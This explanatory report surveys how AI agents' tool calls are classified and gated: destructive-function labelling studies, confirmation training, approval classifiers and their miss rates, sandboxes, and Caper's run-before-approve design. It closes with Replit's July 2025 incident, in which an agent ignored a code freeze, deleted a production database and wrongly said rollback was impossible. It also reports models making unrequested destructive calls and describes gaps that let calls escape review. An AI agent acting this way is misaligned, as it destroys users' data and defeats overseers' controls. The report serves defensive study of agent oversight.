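The annotators agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75. In three cases the two humans disagreed with the two models.

| Function | Question | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
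| `echo` | Does overwriting a file's contents count as deletion? | No | Yes |
| `rmdir` | Is removing an empty folder destructive? | Yes | No |
| `create_ticket` | Does filing a support ticket reach other people? | No | Yes |

The two researchers also disagreed with each other. The first researcher's labels matched each model's on 45 or 46 writes, but his co-author's on only 43. The co-author alone marked six functions as destructive, including unfollowing someone on a social network and pressing a car's brake pedal.

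An earlier majority vote among three of the annotators had classed 17 functions as destructive. A majority vote among all four would have given too much influence to the two models, which both come from Anthropic and agreed on 48 of 49 writes. Kovalenko and Redchych instead counted a function as destructive if any annotator said so, which raised the total to 24. This rule is cautious, but new annotators can add functions to the list and never remove them. Kovalenko and Redchych had also said that their earlier work wrongly labelled `mv`, which moves a file, as destructive, and under this rule one annotator's vote restored that label.

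The number of calls that count as destructive depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, made 70 destructive calls that its tasks did not require under the first researcher's labels, and 201 under the final list. Much of the difference comes from `echo` and `mv`. The models' relative ranking hardly changed, so the disagreement matters less for a benchmark than for an approval system, where each added function can mean more prompts. As with `echo`, it is debatable whether the office assistant's "edit record" tool should count as destructive, and labelling it that way doubled the day's prompts.

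### What models did with the labels

Kovalenko and Redchych then tested whether models behave more carefully when they can see what each function does. They added MCP-style read-only, destructive and idempotent hints to the function descriptions and reran the leaderboard's 800 conversations with Claude Haiku 5.5 and seven open models of at most eight billion parameters.

The hints changed average accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points, and no model's change was statistically significant. Destructive calls beyond those the task required fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. Falcon3-7B changed the most, from 366 such calls to 464.

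The test included no instruction to use the hints, so models might follow them if told to. The simulated user also never answered questions, so a model that stopped to ask permission failed that step. The result still suggests that a label in a tool's description cannot replace a host that reads the label and stops the call.

In a second experiment, a scripted user could answer "yes" or "no" when a model proposed a destructive action. Of the 800 conversations, 712 required at least one destructive call. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six of these with every destructive call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and no other model completed any. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took only part of the test, which included 178 conversations requiring a destructive call.

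The models asked questions, but mostly to clarify the task. Haiku's accuracy rose by 4.4 points when someone answered, but only 3.8% of its destructive calls followed a "yes". Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, received 143 "yes" answers and made no call after 110 of them.

These figures overstate how reckless the models were. The users in these conversations state in full what they want, and someone who has just dictated a message may not want the agent to ask whether to send it. Unrequested destructive calls are better evidence of a problem. Llama-xLAM-2-8B had the highest official score on the leaderboard's basic set of 200 conversations, at 77.0%. Its score fell to 62.5% when unrequested destructive calls and repeated writes counted as failures, because it made 48 such destructive calls. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 17, and its score fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it ahead of Llama-xLAM-2-8B.

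Models made unrequested destructive calls especially often when the function they needed was missing, because they used a destructive one instead. This could matter for hosts that hide forbidden tools from the agent, as GitLab's settings do. The agent may then try to reach the same goal with an available tool that does more damage.

The leaderboard's official score also gives developers little reason to train models to ask for permission. Its sample solutions for the basic set include 322 steps that delete, send or pay without confirmation, and a model that pauses to ask fails the step. In earlier work, the same researchers found that a model they had trained to confirm before acting lost about 1.5 points of accuracy on these tests.

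### Training a model to ask first

That earlier work used EffectWorld, the simulated office assistant whose four effects the first section described. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on examples that included asking before destructive calls. They tested it on the same office tools and on an online shop whose 17 tools had not appeared in training. In both settings, they instructed the model to confirm any irreversible action.

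With the office tools, the first trained version made no unconfirmed destructive calls, while the untrained model made 94. The improvement extended to new kinds of office task, where violations of the safety rules fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task.

In the shop, training made the model less careful. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation seven times in 547 tasks.

| Version of the model | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Tasks completed |
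|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7 | 74% |
| Trained on office examples and unfiltered public data | 37 | 79% |
| Same, with the public data filtered | 24 | 83% |
| Filtered data, with effects shown in tool descriptions and some tools renamed | 19 | 84% |
| Filtered data, with examples of declining when no tool fits | 64 | 74% |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had linked asking for confirmation to particular tool names. They tried to break that link by writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls then fell from 24 to 19, which was not statistically significant, though the share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

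The last version in the table was trained on a different kind of judgement, declining when the available tools could not do what the user wanted. The training made it better at recognising such cases, but also made it buy and refund without asking more often than any other version.

Three other small models showed the same pattern, going from one or two unconfirmed calls before training to between six and 45 after it. Their low starting figures deserve less weight because they initially completed only 8% to 14% of the shop tasks, so they had few chances to pay for anything. All the models in the study had four billion parameters or fewer, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

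When an organisation adds a tool, its model may never have seen that tool in training, as in the shop test. The model's good behaviour with familiar tools is therefore weak evidence of how it will use the new one. The host can still apply the same confirmation rule to any tool that is classified correctly.

### Reading documentation and code

Most organisations don't have a simulator for each of their tools, so they have to classify tools from written evidence. The easiest method is to search for words such as "delete", but the matching program in *When Neither Side Confirms* flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools the paper identified.

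A language model can interpret a description without relying on particular words. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave several models increasing amounts of information about 100 invented tools and asked them to rate each tool's risk from a fixed set of labels, such as low, medium or high. The models were right 63% of the time on average with only the name and 67% with a description. Adding the input and output format and short documentation brought no further improvement. The extra material did help the models identify what a tool needs before it can run, raising their score from 0.72 with a description to a perfect 1.00 with documentation.

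More of the usual documentation may therefore do little to improve risk labels. Babu and Iyer point out that risk also depends on the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy, which a tool's author may not know. They recommend that people review the labels, especially for tools that send, delete or share.

Labels based on tool descriptions can also look more accurate than they are. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used descriptions to judge whether MCP tools might bring untrusted content into an agent's input. Human evaluators agreed with its risk labels less often after reading the source code. On the 97 tools where the study compared its method with a rival, average agreement with the code-based judgements was 69.8% for its own method and 62.9% for the rival.

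If the code is available, a language model can read that instead. The labelling models in *When Neither Side Confirms* did this, and when they disagreed with the human reviewers, they always erred towards "destructive". This is the safer error, but it still causes unnecessary approval prompts. The wording of the request can also bias the result. According to *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a model may rely too much on a tool's description when asked to verify that it matches the code, and may give too much weight to suspicious details when asked to find mismatches.

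Static analysis, the traditional alternative, uses a program to examine the code without running it and look for operations such as deleting a file, executing a command or contacting another computer. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared this with running servers in a sandbox. On nine deliberately vulnerable servers, static analysis missed all seven written in JavaScript, while the sandbox runs identified them. Nine such servers are too few for a general error rate. Static analysis also has trouble with tools that pass requests to another company's service, because the code shows that a request is sent but not what the other company does with it.

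| Evidence | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of names, labels and code patterns, in *When Neither Side Confirms* | Destructive tools flagged, out of those found | 54 of 188 |
| Names and descriptions read by a language model, in Yan's study | Errors under a simulated "never" rule | 14% wrongly allowed, 4% wrongly stopped |
| Name alone, in Babu and Iyer | Correct risk rating | 63% |
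| Name, description, format and documentation, in Babu and Iyer | Correct risk rating | 67% |
| Descriptions, in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* | Agreement with judgements based on code | 69.8% |
| Source code read by language models, in *When Neither Side Confirms* | Agreement with human reviewers | 51 of 56 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the studies used different tools and addressed different questions. Still, the results give little support for letting any of these methods remove an approval prompt without a further check. Wrongly labelling a tool "read" can lead to data loss, which is worse than the unnecessary prompt caused by a wrong "destructive" label. An organisation could reasonably accept automatic labels that add precautions and have a person review those that remove them.

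A web service's specification is another source of evidence because it lists the HTTP method for each operation. A first pass could classify GET as read-only and DELETE as destructive. POST is harder to classify because websites use it for searches, messages and payments, and even GET may delete something, as the Web Accelerator case showed.

Some specifications also list scopes, the permissions attached to a login. Like the read-only credentials described earlier, a scope limits what a tool can do but doesn't show what it does. For example, a tool that only searches mail may hold a login that also allows sending. Classifying that tool by its scope would add needless approval prompts, but it would also reveal that the tool has more access than it needs.

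### Drafting labels for a person to approve

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks, before an agent acts, whether the action can be undone. For each tool that changes something, a person records how its effect could be reversed. A model drafts labels, but the drafts don't take effect.

| Relation | Example from an airline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | None in the airline tested | The reviewer's confidence, up to 1 |
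| The action can be reversed if a condition holds | Change the bags on a reservation | The reviewer's confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates at a cost | Change flights and pay the price difference | Confidence, reduced by the size of the loss |
| The action uses something up | Spend a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The effect leaves the system | Email a certificate to a customer | 0 |

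For example, a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. If an action takes several steps to undo, its score is the lowest of the steps' scores. POLAR rejects any action that scores below 0.80 or that it cannot find a way to undo.

The drafting model reads a tool's documentation and proposes relations from this list. It is instructed to treat the documentation as untrusted, because an author could write "the correct annotation is ..." into it. POLAR ignores each draft until a person approves it. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues wrote the labels by hand, and they don't report how accurate the drafts were.

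POLAR was tested on six models in simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service, mainly for weaker models in the airline service. With Qwen3-8B, for instance, the airline score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. In retail, the score of the stronger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which are irreversible but which customers may legitimately want.

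Detailed labels may not explain the airline gains. When Kang and colleagues kept only the first relation, which no airline tool has, POLAR refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 gain in a separate run where POLAR used the full set of labels to grade each action. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many refusals prevented harm.

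Asking the customer might have avoided some of the losses in retail. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but withheld its comparative results because their archived records conflicted with the figures in the submitted paper.

### Why live services are harder to test

The state comparison works in a simulator because researchers can reset it, see everything it stores and repeat a deletion without doing harm. On a live service, the second step of the procedure might delete a customer's folder, and the fourth might pay an invoice twice. The tester usually can't see the service's whole database, and other users may be changing the same data, so the call may not have caused a difference between two records. Babu and Iyer add that real services restrict logins and limit how often a program can call them.

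A test account avoids some of these problems if the provider offers one, but it may not behave like the real service. For example, its payments may never reach a bank, or its emails may never be delivered.

Logs of ordinary use carry no such risk, but they cover only what people have already done. The leaderboard's sample solutions, written for 200 conversations and their variants, never call 47 of the 128 functions. Real logs can also miss some of what a single tool does. If employees only use "edit record" to correct phone numbers, the log won't show that an optional setting merges two customer records and discards one of them.

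Some effects also appear only later. Suppose a tool archives a folder, and the service deletes archived folders after 30 days. Comparing the folder's state before and immediately after the call would show only that it had moved, so the call would look like a write that the user can reverse.

A correct class can go out of date, since a developer can change what a tool does without changing its description. If the archiving tool began to delete folders immediately, it would move from the write class to the destroy class. Kovalenko and Redchych tied their labels to one version of the leaderboard's software and can regenerate the inferred part with a single command. After an update, people would still have to reconsider which writes are destructive.

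A host can store each tool's class with a fingerprint of the tool's code and definition. If either changes, the host can treat the tool as unlabelled and ask for approval before every call until someone reclassifies it. This works for servers that run on the organisation's own computers. On a remote server, the host would miss a change to the code alone, as OpenAI's daily scans also can. Limits on the tool's login would still apply after such a change if another system enforces them and the server's author cannot alter them.

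## Shell commands and other tools that span every class

Some tools have no fixed class, even when a fingerprint shows that they haven't changed. A shell tool takes a command as its argument and passes it to the operating system. The tool's code is the same whether the command lists a folder or deletes it.

| Class | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `ls invoices` | Lists the files in a folder |
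| Write | `mkdir archive` | Creates a folder |
| Communicate | `mail -s "Update" client@example.com < update.txt` | Emails the contents of a file to a client |
| Transact | `python3 pay_invoice.py 1042` | Runs a script that pays an invoice |
| Destroy | `rm -r invoices` | Deletes the folder and everything in it |

The tool's label has to cover all five commands in the table. If the tool's author labels it destructive, the host asks for approval before listing a folder. If the author labels it read-only, the label is wrong for the other four commands.

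Other composite tools have the same problem, though their arguments reveal different amounts about the effect.

| Tool | Argument | A harmless call | A consequential call | What the argument leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | The text of the query | Look up a customer | Delete the customer table | What any stored function in the query does |
| Browser click | A position on the page, or a button's number | Open a menu | Place an order | What the page shows at that point |
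| Web request | A method, an address and sometimes a body | Check a price | Cancel a booking | What the website does with the request |

A host can often distinguish a lookup from a deletion by reading the query, but it needs the page as well as the coordinates to classify a click, because the coordinates alone don't show whether the click will land on a "Buy now" button.

### The growth of general-purpose tools

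Tools like these make up a growing share of what developers install, according to Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute. The study covered 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein separated perception, reasoning and action, and also recorded whether each server was general-purpose or narrow. A general-purpose server gives an agent access to an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, while a narrow one might connect to a single company's service.

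Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage, and general-purpose tools from 41% to 50%. Stein attributes the first increase mainly to general-purpose tools that control browsers and computers. The two categories overlap, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools. Among tools from registered companies, the share that act grew even faster, from 21% to 71%.

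"Usage" here means downloads of software packages, which Stein could match to 3,854 of the servers. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server that someone installs and never runs still adds to the total. The download figures omit remote servers, and the study doesn't cover tools built into an agent, such as a coding agent's own shell. A language model classified the tools, and human reviewers agreed with 81% of its labels for perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% of its labels for generality. The rise in action tools is large enough that even a lot of mislabelling wouldn't erase it, but the nine-point rise in general-purpose tools is less certain.

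Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk, and a host can attach a strict rule to it. A browser tool can download either a necessary file or malware, so someone has to review individual calls, and that work grows with the tool's popularity.

### Matching the text of a command

Coding agents depend on the shell, so their makers have had to find ways to approve some commands and not others. Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users can reduce the prompts by writing rules that allow a command, ask before running it, or deny it. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that allows `git log *` covers only commands that show a project's history, whereas `git *` covers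 every git command, including those that discard work.

A single call can also contain several commands. `npm test && rm -r build` runs a project's tests and, if they pass, deletes the `build` folder. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits such a line into its parts and runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. CodeBuddy, another coding agent, also evaluates each part separately, according to WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules*.

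Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, but some of them still need their arguments checked. `find` lists matching files but deletes them with `-delete`, so Claude Code asks the user about that form. `ls > out.txt` writes the listing to a file and may replace its contents, so the file needs a separate check. Claude Code also asks the user if it can't parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters. MCP's defaults are similarly cautious.

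Text filters can't provide a firm guarantee, because the same operation can be written in many ways and a rule written for one may miss the others. The rules also don't govern the processes a command starts, according to teaching slides from UT Austin.

Narrow rules can also be tiresome. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer recounts how Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time, in the middle of a software release, whether it could read some logs. The developer first recommended narrow rules, but found within a week that they failed on compound commands and switched to allowing every shell command except those on a deny list.

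Many users have ended up with similarly broad permissions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a user who allows all Python commands to avoid one prompt has in effect moved almost the whole shell into the class that runs without approval.

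### Sandboxes and permission modes

A sandbox makes some of this sorting unnecessary. If a command can change only the project folder and can't reach the network, the host can run it without working out what it does. The sandbox also limits any program the command starts, which text rules can't do. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent lists the sites a command needs, and a classifier, the separate model that reviews calls, checks the list along with the command. If it approves, only that command can reach those sites.

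OpenAI's Codex also disables the network by default. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the optional automatic reviewer in Codex's default sandbox sees only requests that would leave the workspace. A command could therefore delete the only copy of a file inside the workspace without reaching the reviewer.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. The network problem would affect the office assistant more than a programmer's agent, since sending emails and making payments require network access.

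A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, and a permission mode determines whether the host asks for approval before running it. The table simplifies the modes described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

| Mode | Edits inside the project | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Ask | Run read-only commands and ask about others |
| Accept edits | Run | Also run common file commands inside the project, including deletion |
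| Plan | Hold until the user approves a plan | Run read-only commands; for others, ask or use the classifier |
| Auto | Run | Run read-only commands and send others to the classifier |
| Don't ask | Refuse unless a rule allows the edit | Run read-only and pre-approved commands and refuse others |
| Bypass | Run | Run nearly everything |

The second mode sorts tool calls by location more than by consequence. It lets the agent delete files inside the project without asking, on the assumption that the user will review the changes afterwards. Version control can restore a deleted file only if the user had committed it.

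Plan mode asks the user to approve a whole piece of work before it starts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and only 3% of its permission prompts. This gap suggests that users engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they spot more danger in them, because a rejection may mean only that the user wants a different design. Approving a plan also doesn't settle whether each later command stays within it.

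### A model that judges each call

In auto mode, the classifier evaluates each remaining call. Anthropic launched the mode as a research preview in March 2026, and interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents them from swaying the classifier toward approval, and leaving out the results protects it from prompt injection. However, the classifier's input may then not show where a tool call's argument came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

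The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested this on three sets of calls.

| Test set | Calls | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
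| Real calls that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. The 17% miss rate matters more, but it is based on only about nine missed calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

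In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the call as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorised it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's current documentation requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite.

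The alternative to a classifier is human approval, and people approve almost every prompt. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post and 97% according to its August figure. In the August experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user did not explicitly request appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

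Its prompt-injection results are weaker evidence for the classifier. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against the company's latest models, so nearly all of the attacks failed even without the classifier. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, which is a clearer sign that reviewing calls can help.

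BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse figures for auto mode from an independent stress test. The test used 128 scenarios that varied how clearly the user had specified the task and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some actions never reached the classifier because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. Of the excessive actions that did reach it, the classifier let through 70.3%. The scenarios were deliberately harder than ordinary work, so these are not everyday error rates, but vague requests are common enough for the results to matter.

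### Running the command before approving it

Even a careful approver may be unable to judge a command from its text alone. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which is meant to clear out a project's old files and then rebuild it. In one workspace this deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another the project's Makefile, which defines what these commands do, also deletes the source code and its history.

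Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which sits in an isolated container without network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what the command and any programs it starts do. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
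4. A language model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed workspace and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The command therefore runs only once, and an approved change is already in place. In one test, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests it checks the project's dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a password file and tried to connect to three outside addresses, so the approver blocked it.

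#### Test sets and results

Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, contains 682 shell tasks in which a legitimate request can lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. The team built the second, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does what the user wants but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The harmful code may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code, so blocking the twin's command is always a mistake.

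The evaluation compared Caper with six other systems, all using the inexpensive model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. CARE applies fixed rules and refers unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to judge safety. YoloFS, the system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, shows the agent what changed after each command and relies on the agent to reverse any damage. The sixth was Claude Code's auto mode.

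| System | SABER tasks harmed | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks harmed | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | Not applicable |
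| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison with auto mode is the second-last row, which uses the same coding agent and approver model. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the approver instead of Anthropic's usual Claude model, so the auto mode results evaluate its design but not the product as Anthropic ships it.

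YoloFS-Ext also suits Caper, because the harms in YoloFS-Ext are immediate changes to files. Caper's advantage is smaller on SABER and disappears for some kinds of harm. Among tasks that involved destroying data, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 13.0% with auto mode.

The report of observed effects helps Caper's approver recognize harmless commands, as the safe twins show most clearly. The approver blocked 61.8% of the twins without the report and 1.0% with it. When a model instead predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than Caper's 7.8%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

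The report of observed effects doesn't make up for an approver's poor judgement. With a weaker model as approver, adding the report cut needless blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Caper makes the agent stop more often. On SABER, the agent declined or paused in 19.1% of tasks with Caper, up from 9.1% with no approval, and the share of tasks it completed without harm fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. SABER has no matching safe versions of its tasks, so it isn't clear how many of those stops were unnecessary. The added delay was modest, with a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and about half a second of sandbox time for an allowed command.

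Wu and colleagues also had to correct SABER's scoring program, which relied partly on matching text. It had counted `crontab -l`, which lists scheduled jobs, as creating a job, and a database column named `would_delete` as a deletion. Caper had the lowest harm rate under both the original and corrected scoring.

#### What the observed effects leave out

A report covers only one run, so it can miss harm that comes later. A command can add a scheduled job or change a script that will run the next time someone installs or saves the project. The report shows the changed file, and Caper instructs the approver to look for delayed behaviour, but nobody has observed what the new code does. A program may also act differently on another day, or an agent may spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Neither test set includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

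The method also has trouble with the communicate and transact classes. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or a payment, so Caper has to keep the command off the network. The approver can then see that a command tried to reach a payment service, but not what the service would have done. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording program that answers with placeholders. That would reveal the contents of the request, though a script that needs a genuine reply might fail or take a different path. Another approach is to use tools whose effects users can undo after execution, but these can't recall a sent message either.

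### Narrow tools or a decision for each call

An organisation can avoid some of these judgements by splitting a composite tool. Instead of a tool that runs any database query, it could offer separate tools for looking up a customer, correcting a phone number and deleting a record. Each has a fairly stable class, and a person can review it once. The approval prompt can also name the customer and the change instead of showing a query.

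Splitting the shell into separate tools only works if the designer anticipates what people will need. A programmer's agent may use hundreds of commands in combinations nobody listed, and a tool for each would be a clumsy copy of the shell. Leaving a tool out is also risky, since Kovalenko and Redchych found that models often used a destructive function when the one they needed was missing.

| | Narrow tools | A decision for each call |
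|---|---|---|
| When someone decides the class | Once, before use | Every time the agent acts |
| Unforeseen tasks | The agent can't do them, or misuses another tool | The agent can attempt them |
| Typical error | A tool does more than its designer realised | The approver misreads a command or the user's consent |
| Recurring cost | Maintaining the tools | Time and model fees for each decision |

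Narrow tools also add little protection if the broad one remains available. Claude Code users can limit its web-fetching tool to chosen sites, but Anthropic warns that an agent with shell access can still contact any address. A host can recreate the problem by letting the agent combine narrow tools in a program. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the classifier reviews the agent's code once before it runs but doesn't review the tool calls inside it. Deny and ask rules still apply to those calls. MCP's proposed check before each call would help only if the host trusted the server.

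A host can combine the two approaches. Suppose that 12 of the office assistant's 14 daily shell commands either list files or convert invoices to PDF. Two narrow tools could do these jobs without prompts, provided the converter can't overwrite existing files. The host would then ask about only two shell commands, and the day's total would fall from 40 prompts to 28. It could run each of those two commands in a sandbox first and show the user which files changed. Payments would still go through their own tool, and the shell would have no bank credentials, so the agent couldn't use a script to pay an invoice without the prompt that shows the payee and the amount.

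## The Replit database deletion and writes that depend on their target

A payment prompt can show the payee because the call includes it. A command that changes a database often doesn't identify the database, so a reader can't tell from the command alone whether it will alter test data or customer records. Programmers usually keep at least two versions of a system, a test version to experiment on and a live one, also called production, that customers use.

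In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted data from a live database while its user, Jason Lemkin, was still building the app. Replit is a service that lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses.

### What happened to Lemkin's database

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nothing in the software should change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025) quotes him giving the same number just after complaining that the agent had invented 4,000 people, so it is unclear which instruction he repeated eleven times. The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one, and Lemkin reported that when he tried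 another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

The command is known only from the agent's own messages. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes one in which the agent said it ran `npm run db:push` without permission after finding that the database "appeared empty". The agent added that the command had seemed safe because Drizzle, a library for managing databases, had reported no changes. If this is accurate, something else had deleted the data before the command ran. However, the agent's account is weak evidence. In another message it claimed to have destroyed months of work, but SaaStr puts the whole effort at nine days. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised an investigation into what had happened, but Replit does not appear to have published the results.

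The deletion is undisputed. Masad wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and he called this unacceptable. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The figures for the loss come from Lemkin's side. SaaStr lists 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. heise online reports that Lemkin later said the data was real but the app was a demonstration.

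The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory guide already described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's claim deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which would explain the error without any intent to deceive. A worse error would be to describe a permanent loss as reversible, so a host shouldn't relax an approval rule because the model says an action can be undone.

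Masad announced separate test and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr welcomed these measures but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent returns to work.

### One command against four databases

Whatever deleted Lemkin's data, `npm run db:push` is a good example of a command whose effect depends on its target. In projects that use Drizzle, it typically compares the database structure described in the code with a real database and changes the database to match. According to the documentation for Sadie, a small software project, Drizzle cannot recognise a renamed column. If a programmer renames `phone` to `mobile`, Drizzle deletes the `phone` column, along with the phone numbers in it, and adds a new `mobile` column.

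The command doesn't name a database. It usually reads the address from a setting such as `DATABASE_URL`, which can have a different value on each system. Suppose an agent renames the column and runs the command with a login that can change the database.

| Target | Effect | Class | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty test database made for this task | Changes a structure that holds no data | Write | Run and log |
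| Test database shared by a team | Deletes sample numbers that colleagues may be using | Write if someone can reload them, otherwise destroy | Run and log if a copy exists, otherwise ask |
| Temporary copy of the live database | Deletes numbers from the copy only | Write | Run without network access, then report what disappeared |
| Live database | Deletes every customer's phone number | Destroy | Refuse; a person applies the change after seeing what it would remove |

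The third row blocks the network because the copy contains real customers' details, which the agent could otherwise send elsewhere.

A different login or command would also change the table. With a read-only login, the command would fail on all four databases. If the programmer added an empty column instead of renaming one, the change would be easy to correct even on the live database. The class therefore depends on the tool, its arguments, the target and the credential. MCP's labels describe only the tool, though its proposed check before each call would also cover the arguments. A host that cannot identify the target should treat it as live.

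None of this would have helped Lemkin much, because his test database and his live database were the same one. A host could have asked for approval before every change, but there was no separate, harmless database where it could have let changes through without asking.

### PocketOS, April 2026

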